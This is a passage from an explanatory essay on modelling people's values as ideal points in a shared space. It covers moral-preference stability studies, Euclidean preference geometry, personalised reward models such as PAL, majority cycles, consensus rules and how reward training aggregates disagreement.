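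When Americans instead compared abstract principles, such as respect for authority, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' answers was only 0.37. A map of values based on judgements of principles would therefore place the two groups much further apart than one based on judgements of particular acts.

These correlations compare groups, so they don't show that any two individuals would rank the 74 acts in the same order. The descriptions also covered only wrongdoing, so participants had no chance to call an act too honest or too loyal. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected any mean between extremes.

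### Positions that reject the middle

In the biblical story, Solomon offers to divide a baby between two women who both claim to be its mother. The real mother would rather give the child up than accept half. Her preferences are coherent, but they have two peaks on the line from none of the baby to all of it, one at each end.

People who see morality as absolute might reject compromises in the same way. *Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2025) reports nine studies by the psychologist Namrata Goyal and colleagues. In one, participants judged how immoral 11 practices were, including gun ownership, abortion and bribery, and said whether they would ban each. People who thought a practice more immoral were more likely to want a ban, and this link was stronger among conservatives. Another study found that this difference was mainly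 due to conservatives' greater tendency to believe in absolute moral rules.

But people who want a ban may still prefer a compromise to no rules at all. Suppose the options are to ban hunting, restrict it or allow it freely. Someone who wants a ban and sees restrictions as the next best option has single-peaked preferences, with the peak at one end of the line. Someone who wants a ban but would rather have no rules than weak ones, because they think restrictions make hunting respectable, ranks the middle option last, so their preferences are not single-peaked. Both would sign a petition for a ban, so Goyal's results are compatible with either kind of preference. Protected values are also compatible with both, since a person who refuses to trade a value away may still want to lose as little of it as possible.

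In Egan's surveys, double-peaked preferences were less common on issues where people disagreed about the goal, which suggests that moral disputes may produce fewer of them than we might expect. Voters who all want better schools can agree that the present policy is failing and prefer either alternative to it. Opponents in a dispute over abortion have no such shared goal, and a compromise usually gives each side part of what it wants.

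Moral absolutism also seems open to influence. In the last of the nine studies, participants read invented social media comments before deciding whether to sign a real petition to ban hunting. Those who read comments presenting morality as relative were significantly less likely to sign than those who read absolutist comments.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

If a few comments can change what people support, their moral preferences may not be stable enough to have a peak. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, participants departed from their usual choice at most 1 percent of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 percent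 of the time on controversial pairs. Accidental clicks can't explain much of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time. They did so more often when several considerations favoured each patient. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from their more frequent choice a little less than half the time, so most of these answers were far from random.

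Some wavering is compatible with a fixed ideal point, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts it whenever two options are nearly equally good. Keswani and colleagues used that model to estimate how close each participant considered the two patients in a pair, and found that participants changed their answers more when the patients were closer. This wavering makes a peak harder to locate, but it doesn't mean that the peak has moved.

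For some participants, the ideal point may really have moved. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The predictions of a person's models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. In a group of 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, the weights on features such as years of life gained and number of children changed considerably. Noise in 60 choices can change the fitted weights even if the person hasn't changed. But a constant level of noise wouldn't make a model less accurate over time, and this group's models usually made more errors as time passed. Either these people's priorities were shifting or they were becoming less careful.

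Answers can change much more with a question's wording than over a few days. In a March 2026 poll of 1,035 American adults, Strength In Numbers found that results differed by up to 60 points between versions of the same broad question on immigration or transgender rights. One immigration version was about an "amnesty" for people who had entered the country illegally, and another was about a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants who had lived in the country for at least a decade, paid tax and passed a background check. These versions differ in substance as well as tone, so part of the gap may reflect a stable preference for strict conditions, which an ideal point estimated from either question alone would not capture.

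Even an orderly change can be hard to interpret. Many of the steadier participants in the kidney study relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, giving more weight to the one they cared about most. They may have worked out what mattered to them, so an AI system should follow their later choices. But if they had grown tired and started taking a shortcut, which may also be true, their earlier choices are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

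## Can many people's ideal points share one space?

Even if every member of a group has stable preferences and ranks options by distance from an ideal point, a space with few dimensions may not fit everyone's rankings. The three people introduced earlier, who ranked three options ABC, BCA and CAB, needed a plane instead of a line. Larger groups can need many more dimensions, and each added dimension weakens the claim that their values share a space.

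### How many dimensions can a group need?

Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, worked out how many dimensions straight-line distance needs. Suppose that I people rank A options and the map has d dimensions. Some preference profiles don't fit whenever

$$d < \min(I-1,\; A-1)$$

For 1,000 people and 100 options, only a map with at least 99 dimensions can hold every possible profile.

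Four people and four options are enough to defeat a plane. Each person's ranking starts one place further along the same cycle:

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 4 | D, A, B, C |

The point of a triangle that lies furthest from you is always a corner, so an option inside the triangle formed by the other three can't be anyone's last choice. Here every option is someone's last choice, so the options must be the four corners of a quadrilateral. Suppose it is a parallelogram with A opposite C and B opposite D. Writing |pA| for the distance from a person at p to option A, the quantity

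$$\big(|pA|^2+|pC|^2\big)-\big(|pB|^2+|pD|^2\big)$$

is then the same for every point p in the plane. But person 1 is nearer to A than to B and nearer to C than to D, so for that person it must be negative. Person 2 is nearer to B than to C and nearer to D than to A, so for that person it must be positive. The two people can't both be on the map. If A is opposite B, persons 1 and 3 contradict each other in the same way, and if A is opposite D, persons 2 and 4 do. For quadrilaterals that aren't parallelograms, the argument needs unequal weights on the squared distances, but two of the four people still conflict.

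Adding a third dimension solves the problem. If the options are the corners of a pyramid with four equal triangular faces, all 24 rankings are possible. Removing any one person also solves it, because three people's rankings of up to seven options always fit in a plane. Bulteau and Chen showed this by using a computer to find a map for each of about 12.7 million profiles. With eight options, some sets of three people's rankings don't fit in a plane.

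### Do real rankings fit a plane?

The theorem shows only that some profiles don't fit, and these might be rare. Thorburn and colleagues therefore asked how common they are when every voter picks a ranking at random. By their formula, if 100 such voters rank four options, there is at least a 94 percent chance that their rankings contain a cycle that can't fit in a plane. With eight options, the chance is at least 99.7 percent. The formula gives only lower bounds because it counts only some of the ways a cycle can arise. The true figure for four options is almost 100 percent, since a plane can represent at most 18 of the 24 possible rankings and 100 random voters would almost certainly use more than 18.

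A profile that doesn't fit exactly might still fit approximately. Thorburn and colleagues also considered adding a new person with a random ranking to the best possible map of a large and varied group. They counted the pairs of options that the map must put in the wrong order for this person, even at the best available location. In some cases, the average is at least 7 percent of all pairs, which would be about three of the 45 pairs among ten options. This is also a lower bound, so the real error could be much larger.

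Both results assume that all rankings are equally likely, and Thorburn and colleagues say it is unclear how the bounds would change without that assumption. Real opinions are correlated; for example, voters who put one environmentalist party first probably rank another one highly too. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, in *Algorithmic Recognition of 2-Euclidean Preferences*, tested 7,741 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. They proved that 91.5 percent of the sets don't fit a plane, found that about 4 percent do, and could not settle the rest within an hour each.

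Requiring an exact fit is a strict test, because a single voter can make it fail. Escoffier and colleagues also looked for a plane that fits as many voters as possible. The table compares the average share of voters they could fit with the share of all possible rankings that a plane can represent. The second share is roughly the proportion of voters that the best plane would fit in a very large group of random voters.

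| Options | Rankings a plane can hold | Share of all rankings | Real voters fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 of 120 | 38% | 87% |
| 6 | 101 of 720 | 14% | 59% |
| 7 | 197 of 5,040 | 4% | 60% |
| 8 | 351 of 40,320 | 0.9% | 42% |

Real voters fit far better than random ones. The figures in the last column are minimums, because the search didn't try every combination of voters. But some sets contain few voters, and small groups are easy to fit. With eight options, the search still left out more than half of the voters on average.

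Escoffier and colleagues let the computer put the options wherever they fitted best, so positions fixed in advance can't explain these misfits. Fixed positions might explain the misfits among the American voters whom Henry and Mourifié studied.

Finding the best map is difficult even when one exists. *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Peters, 2016) shows that a computer can quickly decide whether a profile fits a line, but that the problem is NP-hard for a plane and for every higher fixed number of dimensions, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Some profiles fit a plane only with coordinates whose number of digits grows exponentially with the size of the profile.

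Approximate methods avoid this difficulty but can produce useless maps. If a map puts all the people at the centre of a circle and all the options on its edge, every person is equally far from every option. A program that treats ties as small errors will give this map quite a good score, even though the map contains no information about anyone's preferences.

Finding positions for the people and the options together is hard. If the options' positions are already known, each choice places the person's ideal point on one side of a straight boundary, and a computer can easily find a point that satisfies all the boundaries, if there is one. AI researchers therefore learn the options' positions once, from many users, and then find each new user's ideal point in the same space.

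### How PAL builds a shared map

PAL, Chen and colleagues' method, is the most direct use of Coombs's model in AI alignment. One of its two versions, PAL-A, gives each user one fixed ideal point.

1. An existing AI model turns each prompt and response into an embedding. A small neural network f then maps this list of numbers to a point in a new space. Everyone shares f, which is meant to put two responses close together when people would find them similar.
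2. The space contains K prototypes, which are ideal points for imaginary typical users. Training determines where they go.
3. Each real user i has K weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The user's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes:

$$a_i = w_{i1}p_1 + \dots + w_{iK}p_K$$

4. The responses' squared distances from this point take the place of scores in a formula such as Bradley–Terry.
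5. Training fits f, the prototypes and all the weights together to the users' recorded choices. With the Bradley–Terry formula, each choice contributes the loss

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,d^2_{\text{chosen}}-d^2_{\text{rejected}}}\big)$$

which is small when the chosen response is much nearer to the user's ideal point than the rejected one.

Strictly speaking, step 3 averages first, and f then maps the result into the new space. The order makes no difference if f is linear.

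Suppose the space has only one dimension, the length of an answer in hundreds of words. One prototype is at 100 words and the other is at 300. A user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 then has an ideal length of 250 words. The squared distance from this ideal is 0.25 for a 200-word answer and 1 for a 350-word answer, so the model gives the shorter answer a 68 percent chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.39 if the user chooses the shorter answer, but if they choose the longer one, the loss is 1.14 and training shifts their weights towards the second prototype.

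To place a new user, Chen and colleagues keep f and the prototypes fixed and learn only the weights. With two prototypes, they need to learn only one number. In the example, a new user who picks 150 words over 250 probably has an ideal below 200 words, so the first prototype should get more than half the weight. Before the user has answered anything, PAL can start them at the average of the existing users.

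Chen and colleagues also prove that with prototypes, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly in proportion to K, if f is linear and there are enough training users. Without prototypes, the best earlier guarantee grew with the length of the embedding, which is usually far greater than K. When f is linear, distance in the new space is the same as the weighted distance described earlier, with one table of weights W for everyone, so people can differ in their ideals but not in how they trade one kind of shortfall against another.

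### One point per person, or one per prompt?

A fixed ideal point is awkward for a chatbot because good responses to different prompts can have little in common. If a user likes both a bedtime story and an explanation of a tax form, PAL-A has to put both near the same point. It can if the coordinates describe how well a response suits its prompt rather than what the response contains. But then f, which all users share, contains much of the judgement about what makes a response good, and the ideal point records only how the user's taste differs from other people's.

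PAL-B, the second version, lets the point move. It maps each response x to a point f(x) at distance 1 from the origin. Each prototype is now a function that turns a prompt into a vector, and a user's weights mix these vectors into a single vector q(c) for the prompt c. The model scores the response by the inner product f(x)·q(c), a weighted sum of the response's coordinates in which q(c) supplies the weights. (Chen and colleagues write the score as a cost, with lower values better, so q(c) is the negative of their vector.)

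As we saw earlier, when all the options lie equally far from the origin, ranking them by a weighted sum is the same as ranking them by distance from the point whose coordinates are the weights. So for a given user and prompt, the response with the highest inner product is the one nearest to q(c).

PAL-B thus gives a user a separate ideal point for each prompt. If it predicts choices well, that supports the claim that people rank the possible answers to a single question by distance from a point, but not the claim that one point represents all of a person's values. The user's list of weights stays the same from prompt to prompt, but it shows where the user sits among other users, not which response the user would like best.

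Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They got PAL-A to perform competitively in most settings, but say this can take more engineering effort. On one set of choices between images, PAL-A predicted 69.3 percent correctly and PAL-B predicted 71.1 percent. This gap is only weak evidence against fixed ideal points, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

### What PAL's results show

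The most impressive results come from summaries of Reddit posts. Chen and colleagues compared PAL-B with two versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Standard DPO treats all users alike, while P-DPO also learns about each user in the training data. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, for users in the training data and for new users.

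| Method | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| PAL-B, small | 79.5 | 74.7 |
| PAL-B, large | 92.8 | 91.6 |

The gap for unseen users arises partly because PAL-B received ten answers from each new user, while P-DPO cannot use such answers and treats every new user as generic. The experiment shows that a few answers help, but not that an ideal-point model uses them better than another personalised model would.

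The disagreement in this test was also artificial, because the dataset assigns each choice by the length of the summaries instead of using people's real choices. A majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. Ten answers per user are therefore needed only to tell which of the two groups the user belongs to, and PAL beat the other methods with only two. The rule also has no peak in the middle, because someone who always prefers the longer summary has no favourite length. PAL-B could succeed by finding the direction in which length increases and assigning the two groups opposite preferences along it.

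PAL-B was tested against PickScore, a leading model that makes the same predictions for everyone, on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between AI-generated images. On test data from the dataset's first version, PickScore was right 71.9 percent of the time and PAL-B 71.1 percent. On test data from the second version that didn't overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL-B was right 70.5 percent of the time and PickScore 68.0 percent. PAL-B has only 6.3 million trained parameters, compared with PickScore's 986 million, although it also relies on a large image model whose parameters stay fixed.

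These gains don't come from giving people different ideals. Chen and colleagues found that PAL beat the best previous model even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same preferences. The dataset contains little disagreement. Of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one person judged, people disagreed on only 701, and they never disagreed in the validation and test sets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which told people what criteria to use. They criticize other popular datasets for the same problem. Some of those datasets' creators hired or kept only people who agreed with the researchers.

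Chen and colleagues created disagreement by adding red or blue filters to some of the images and simulating one group that prefers red and another that prefers blue. With as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL-B reached 95.2 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for a model that treats everyone alike. In a separate simulation, they drew users' ideal points at random between known prototypes, and PAL-A recovered them. These tests show that the training procedure can find different ideals when they exist, but not that real people's preferences have this structure, because the researchers built it into the data.

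### Do personalised models need ideal points?

Several other personalised reward models describe users without ideal points. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn a small set of basis rewards, which are scoring functions that all users share. Each user has a list of weights, and their personal reward is the weighted sum

$$r_i(x) = w_{i1}R_1(x)+\dots+w_{iB}R_B(x)$$

One basis reward might favour detail and another brevity, though training produces them without labels. As in PAL, we only have to learn the weights for a new user. The approach assumes that a table of every user's score for every response has low rank, meaning that a few rows can be combined to produce all the others.

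Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of this model. Its inner product is a weighted sum of the scores that the separate prototypes would give. PAL-A is a special case too if f is linear. Measuring positions in the space that f produces, and writing a for the weighted average of the prototypes, we have

$$\sum_k w_k\|x-p_k\|^2 = \|x-a\|^2 + \text{a constant}$$

where the constant is the same for every response. Adding up the prototypes' squared distances with a user's weights therefore ranks responses exactly as distance from the user's own ideal point does. In the example of answer lengths, giving weights of 0.25 and 0.75 to the errors from 100 and 300 words produces one peak at 250 words.

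Weighted sums can also represent people whom a shared metric can't. Suppose two users both want 200 words and a formal tone, but one cares mostly about length and the other about tone. On a PAL-A map, users with the same ideal point must agree about every pair of responses. A weighted sum can treat the error in length and the error in tone as separate basis rewards, so these two users can have the same favourite but different priorities. Weighted sums can also represent someone who always wants more detail and so has no favourite.

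Weighted sums include the ideal-point model as well as many others, so their success is not evidence that people have ideal points. PAL's success does not show that the points are necessary either, because some weighted sum would have made the same predictions. Assuming ideal points could still help when data are scarce, since a narrower model has less to learn, but only if the assumption is roughly true. Training both kinds of model on the same few answers from real people, with the same underlying language model and the same number of weights per user, would test whether it helps.

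*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also models each user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly learns features of responses, then fits a new user's weights by logistic regression, a standard method that doesn't get stuck in solutions that are only locally best. A few dozen ranked pairs were enough to personalise the model to a new user. A shared map is attractive because it needs little data from each person, but this advantage comes from having few numbers to learn per person, whether or not those numbers describe a point that the person likes best.

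### Tests on real users

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, compared several personalised methods on people's actual choices. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, which contains everyday requests, and PRISM, which focuses on values and controversial opinions. To find cases where personal taste matters, they kept only pairs of responses on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 users in Chatbot Arena, with a median of 7 pairs each, and 723 in PRISM, with a median of 22.

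The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly, using Llama language models with 3 billion (3B) or 8 billion (8B) parameters. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge that knows nothing about the user | 54.2 | 53.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
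| Group Preference Optimization | 53.9 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| SynthesizeMe | 54.8 | 61.6 | 52.1 | 55.2 |

Variational Preference Learning compresses a user's past choices into a list of numbers. A neural network can use these numbers in any way that helps, without computing a distance. Group Preference Optimization trains a network to predict a group's choices from a few examples. SynthesizeMe uses a language model to generate possible reasons for a user's earlier choices, keep the reasons that help predict other choices, and turn them into a short written description of the user for an AI judge to read.

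No method has the highest score in every column. PAL leads in the first, but the margins of error for Chatbot Arena are about 4 to 6 points, so its lead could be due to chance. With the larger model on PRISM, where the margins are below 2 points, Variational Preference Learning clearly beats PAL. PAL does better than the uninformed judge in all four columns, but part of its advantage may come from tastes that most users share, because it learned from other users' choices, which the judge did not see. Ryan and colleagues' version of PAL scores by inner product, as PAL-B does, so the comparison doesn't test fixed ideal points.

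PAL's scores here are far below the 92 percent it reached on the Reddit summaries. Ryan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, and people sometimes reverse their own choices, so no method could score 100 percent. Still, when users really disagree, a few answers give only a rough estimate of a user's ideal point. For PRISM, telling the judge about a user's demographic background raised its accuracy to 55.0 percent with the smaller model and 54.1 percent with the larger one, close to PAL's accuracy.

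Even if such a map were more accurate, it might not represent values. Ryan and colleagues note that a choice between two responses doesn't show whether the person was reacting to the content or the presentation. Someone who prefers a cautious answer about abortion to a blunt one may agree with what it says, or may just like its longer, more polite style. A map trained on such choices could place people by their taste in style and still predict many of their choices correctly.

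People who differ from the users in the training data are the most likely to be misplaced. In PAL, every user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, so it can't lie outside the region they enclose. If the prototypes are at 100 and 300 words, a new user who wants 500 is placed at 300, however many questions they answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest learning new prototypes as new users arrive, but leave that to future work.

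An average over all users can hide such errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for representing differing preferences, warns that a model can match a population's overall pattern of responses while systematically misrepresenting particular groups. If 95 percent of users lie within the region the prototypes enclose, a map that predicts their choices well can score highly overall even if it is wrong about the other 5 percent.

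## Do many ideal points yield one shared target?

Even if a map places every user correctly, a developer who trains one system for all of them still needs a single target point. Whether the users' ideal points determine that target depends largely on how many dimensions the map has.

### The median on a line

Suppose five people want a country to give 1, 3, 4, 5 and 12 percent of its income in foreign aid. If their preferences are single-peaked, Black's result implies that the median, 4 percent, beats any other budget in a majority vote. The people at 1, 3 and 4 are a majority, and they prefer 4 percent to any higher budget because raising the budget above 4 percent moves it away from all three ideals. The people at 4, 5 and 12 prefer 4 percent to any lower budget for the same reason. The argument works for any odd number of people and uses only the single peaks, not the sizes of the distances.

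The median also gives nobody a reason to lie. The person who wants 12 percent gains nothing by claiming to want 50, because the middle favourite is still 4, and claiming to want less than 4 can only lower the median. The average of the five favourites is 5 percent, but the same person could raise it to exactly 12 by claiming to want 47.

In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin showed that any rule that uses only people's favourites, treats everyone alike and never rewards lying must take the median of those favourites and some fixed ballots that the designer adds in advance. Adding four ballots at zero to the five above makes the median 1 percent, the lowest real favourite. Following the middle person and following the most reluctant one therefore both protect against lying, so we need another reason to choose between them.

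### Majorities that cycle

In two dimensions, there may be no option that wins every vote. For example, suppose three voters rank the options a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0.5, 0.87) by straight-line distance from their own ideal points.

| Voter's ideal point | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.89 | a, b, c |
| (0.85, 0.26) | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.70 | b, c, a |
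| (0.35, 0.61) | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.30 | c, a, b |

Option a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. So there is no Condorcet winner, even though every voter has a clear ideal and all the ideals lie in the same space.

The compromise point (0.5, 0.29) is about 0.35 from every voter and beats each of a, b and c by two votes to one, but other points beat it. In the next table, each proposal beats the one above it by two votes to one.

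| Proposal | Distance from voter 1 | Distance from voter 2 | Distance from voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.29) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (0.64, 0) | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| (−0.3, 0.6) | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.65 |

After three majority votes, the group has moved from the compromise to a point that all three voters like less. A developer who repeatedly replaces the current version with one that most users prefer could follow a similar path.

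In 1967, Charles Plott identified when a point is safe from such votes. With an odd number of voters and Euclidean preferences, the point must be some voter's ideal, and the other voters must form pairs whose members lie in exactly opposite directions from it. A rival proposal can then attract at most one member of each pair, and the voter at the centre breaks the tie. Real groups almost never have this exact balance, and a small change in one person's views can upset it.

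Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when every point can be beaten by another in a majority vote, a sequence of such votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result to other smooth preferences in 1978. Their theorem shows that such paths exist, not that groups follow them. Leading a group along one requires someone who controls the agenda and can propose any point, and voters who choose the option they prefer at each step without looking ahead. In a large population spread evenly around a centre, only nearby points can beat the centre, so the first steps away from it are small.

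### Which centre?

When no option wins every vote, we can still compute a central point in several ways. The mean of the ideal points minimises the sum of squared distances, a second point minimises the sum of distances, and a third minimises the largest distance. For the five aid budgets, these points are 5, 4 and 6.5 percent.

Suppose five residents of a town say what share of a budget surplus should go to parks and what share to libraries. Three want to save all of it, which puts them at (0, 0). One wants 10 percent for parks and nothing for libraries, and one wants the reverse.

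| Target | What it minimises | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Total distance | 20 | 10 |
| (2, 2) | Total squared distance | 25.0 | 8.2 |
| (5, 5) | Largest distance | 35.4 | 7.1 |

Saving everything gives three residents exactly what they want and ignores the other two. Spending 5 percent on each leaves all five equally dissatisfied. Which is better depends on whether a large loss to one person outweighs smaller losses to several others, a moral question we can't answer from the ideal points.

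In the plane, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their ideals under any of these three rules. Taking the median on each axis separately prevents this for Euclidean preferences, but the result then depends on the choice of axes. For the three voters in the cycle, the result is (0.35, 0.26) with the original axes and (0.63, 0.33) with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, even though the voters' views are the same.

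### Combining value systems

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, turned the choice of centre into a setting. They describe a value system by a list of numbers, which record how strongly someone prefers each value to each other value and how well each action serves each value. If xᵢₖ is the k-th number for person i and wᵢ is that person's weight, the consensus is the list s that minimises

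$$\Big(\sum_i w_i \sum_k |x_{ik}-s_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

This applies the same Lp family to disagreements between people instead of shortfalls on different values. With p = 1 and equal weights, each number in the consensus is a median. With p = 2, it is the weighted mean. The utilitarian setting is still p = 1, and the egalitarian one is p = ∞, where only the largest disagreement counts.

They illustrated the method with survey data from 34 European countries, treating each country as one member of the group. The two values were religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its citizens who considered religion important, so 0.5 means indifference. They used the answers of religious and non-religious citizens to score divorce and adoption by same-sex couples under each value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

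| Weights | p | Preference for religiosity | Adoption, judged by religiosity | Adoption, judged by permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 |
| Equal | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 |
| Population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| Population | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 |

With p = 1, weighting countries by population reverses the preference between the two values and turns the consensus on adoption from negative to positive. With p = ∞, the egalitarian setting, the weights have no effect. The consensus of 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22, and the other 32 countries could move anywhere between them without changing it. This makes the egalitarian setting easy to manipulate, since Georgia could pull the consensus towards itself by reporting a more extreme preference.

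The ethical labels also assume that someone's distance from the consensus measures how badly off they are. A couple barred from adopting could lose far more than a voter elsewhere who disapproves of their adopting, even if both are equally far from the consensus.

A single consensus may represent almost nobody if people's values form separate clusters. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) therefore compute several agreements. Each person has a value system and a limit on how far they will concede. The algorithm links people who are within each other's limits. It then repeatedly moves each person's position towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling it back towards that person's original value system. Links break or form as positions change, and each connected group settles on its own agreement.

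In a test on 876 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy, distance limits wide enough to include everyone produced one agreement. Setting the limits at the median distance between participants produced eight, and the average distance between group members' weightings of the values fell from 0.25 to 0.08. Becoming the country's sustainable energy supplier ranked first among six policies under one group's agreement and last under another's. For the European survey, limits at the median distance split the countries into two groups. One was mostly western and leaned towards permissiveness. The other was mostly eastern, but included Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity.

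Participants were generally closer to these agreements than to Lera-Leri and colleagues' single consensus, as expected, since more targets make it easier to be near one. If everyone formed a group of one, nobody would concede anything. The number of groups depends on the limits, which the researchers took from the data instead of asking participants how far they would concede. Having several agreements also helps only where several policies are possible. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different areas, which would work if people who agree also live near one another.

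### How much distance can a vote waste?

These methods need to know where everyone stands, but an election usually collects only rankings. The theory of metric distortion measures what this missing information can cost. It assumes that voters and candidates have positions in some unknown metric space and that each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio between the winner's total distance from the voters and that of the best candidate:

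$$\text{distortion} = \max \frac{\text{total distance to the winner}}{\text{total distance to the best candidate}}$$

where the maximum covers every election and every set of distances that fits its rankings.

Suppose half the voters prefer A, half prefer B, and the rule elects A. The voters who prefer A might be almost midway between the candidates, 1 unit from each, while those who prefer B are exactly at B, 2 units from A. The average distance is then 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B, a ratio of 3. If the rule elected B instead, the ratio could still be 3, because the voters who prefer B could be the ones near the midpoint, with the others exactly at A. Every rule that always elects the same winner from the same rankings therefore has a distortion of at least 3.

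With two candidates, majority rule never does worse than this. Suppose at least half the voters prefer A, and let D be the distance between A and B. By the triangle inequality, anyone who prefers A is at least D/2 from B, so the average distance to B is at least D/4. Electing A instead of B adds nothing to the distance for these voters and at most D for each of the others, so it raises the average by at most D/2. That is at most twice the average distance to B, so the average distance to A is at most 3 times the average distance to B.

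Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, describe the known result that a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3 with any number of candidates. One such rule, Plurality Veto, gives each candidate a point for every first-place vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, and the last candidate left wins.

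Rules that use chance can do better. In the example with A and B, tossing a coin reduces the expected ratio to 2. The best known randomised rule guarantees an expected ratio of at most 2.1248 in any election, and no rule can guarantee less than 2.1126. Such rules may give candidates whom most voters find unacceptable some chance of winning. Seddighin and Seddighin prove that a lottery between two candidates can always achieve an expected ratio below 3, though the improvement they prove is extremely small. No such lottery can guarantee a ratio below 7/3.

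These are worst cases, and a cycle need not be that bad. For the three voters above, the total distances to a, b and c are 1.89, 1.89 and 1.90, so it hardly matters which of the three wins. The guarantees also assume that a unit of distance matters equally for everyone, and without that assumption the total has no moral significance.

### What reward training does with disagreement

AI developers also combine many people's comparisons, usually without calling it voting. Fitting one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's choices is close to using the Borda count. In its usual form, this voting rule gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Here, a response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

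Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an ideal case, in which the developer knows the true share of people who prefer each response to each other one, and the model can give every response any score. At the best fit, changing one response's score slightly can't improve the fit. This requires the model's average predicted chance that y beats an alternative z to equal the real average:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

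The right-hand side rises with r(y), so responses with higher Borda scores get higher rewards. If training maximises the reward without penalising drift from the original model, it always selects the Borda winner, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains.

The Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner, a problem that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the failures that alignment inherits from voting theory. This can happen even when all answers and users lie on a line. Suppose answers A, B and C are at 0, 3 and 4, three users are at 1, and two users are at 3. The median user is at 1, and A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But A beats a random alternative 60 percent of the time, while B does so 70 percent, because all five users prefer B to C. Standard training therefore gives B the highest score.

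If we remove C, A has the higher score, so the winner depends on an answer that is nobody's favourite. C is also similar to B. This matters in practice because language models produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of versions in the training data can change the scores. One remedy gives less weight to responses that are close to many others. It needs a metric to decide which responses are close, so the developer's choice of distance affects even a method that has no ideal points.

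B is the right choice if the goal is to minimise the five users' total distance from the chosen option, which is 9 for A and 6 for B. But if the three users at 1 were at 0 instead, their rankings would be the same, and the totals would be 6 for A and 9 for B. So we can't tell from rankings alone which option has the smaller total.

Real choices contain a little more information, because people are less consistent when two responses are close in quality. Halpern and colleagues report results that use this to judge standard training by average utility. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by η. If η is 3, a person picks a perfect response over a worthless one 95 percent of the time. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the Borda winner's average utility grows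 at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η².

This is a partial defence of standard training, because the possible loss is limited when people choose noisily. But the loss grows as their choices become more decisive and reveal less about how much they care. Nash learning from human feedback has a worst-case ratio of about η/2 when η is large, and no method can do better with one comparison per person.

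### Cycles in the training data

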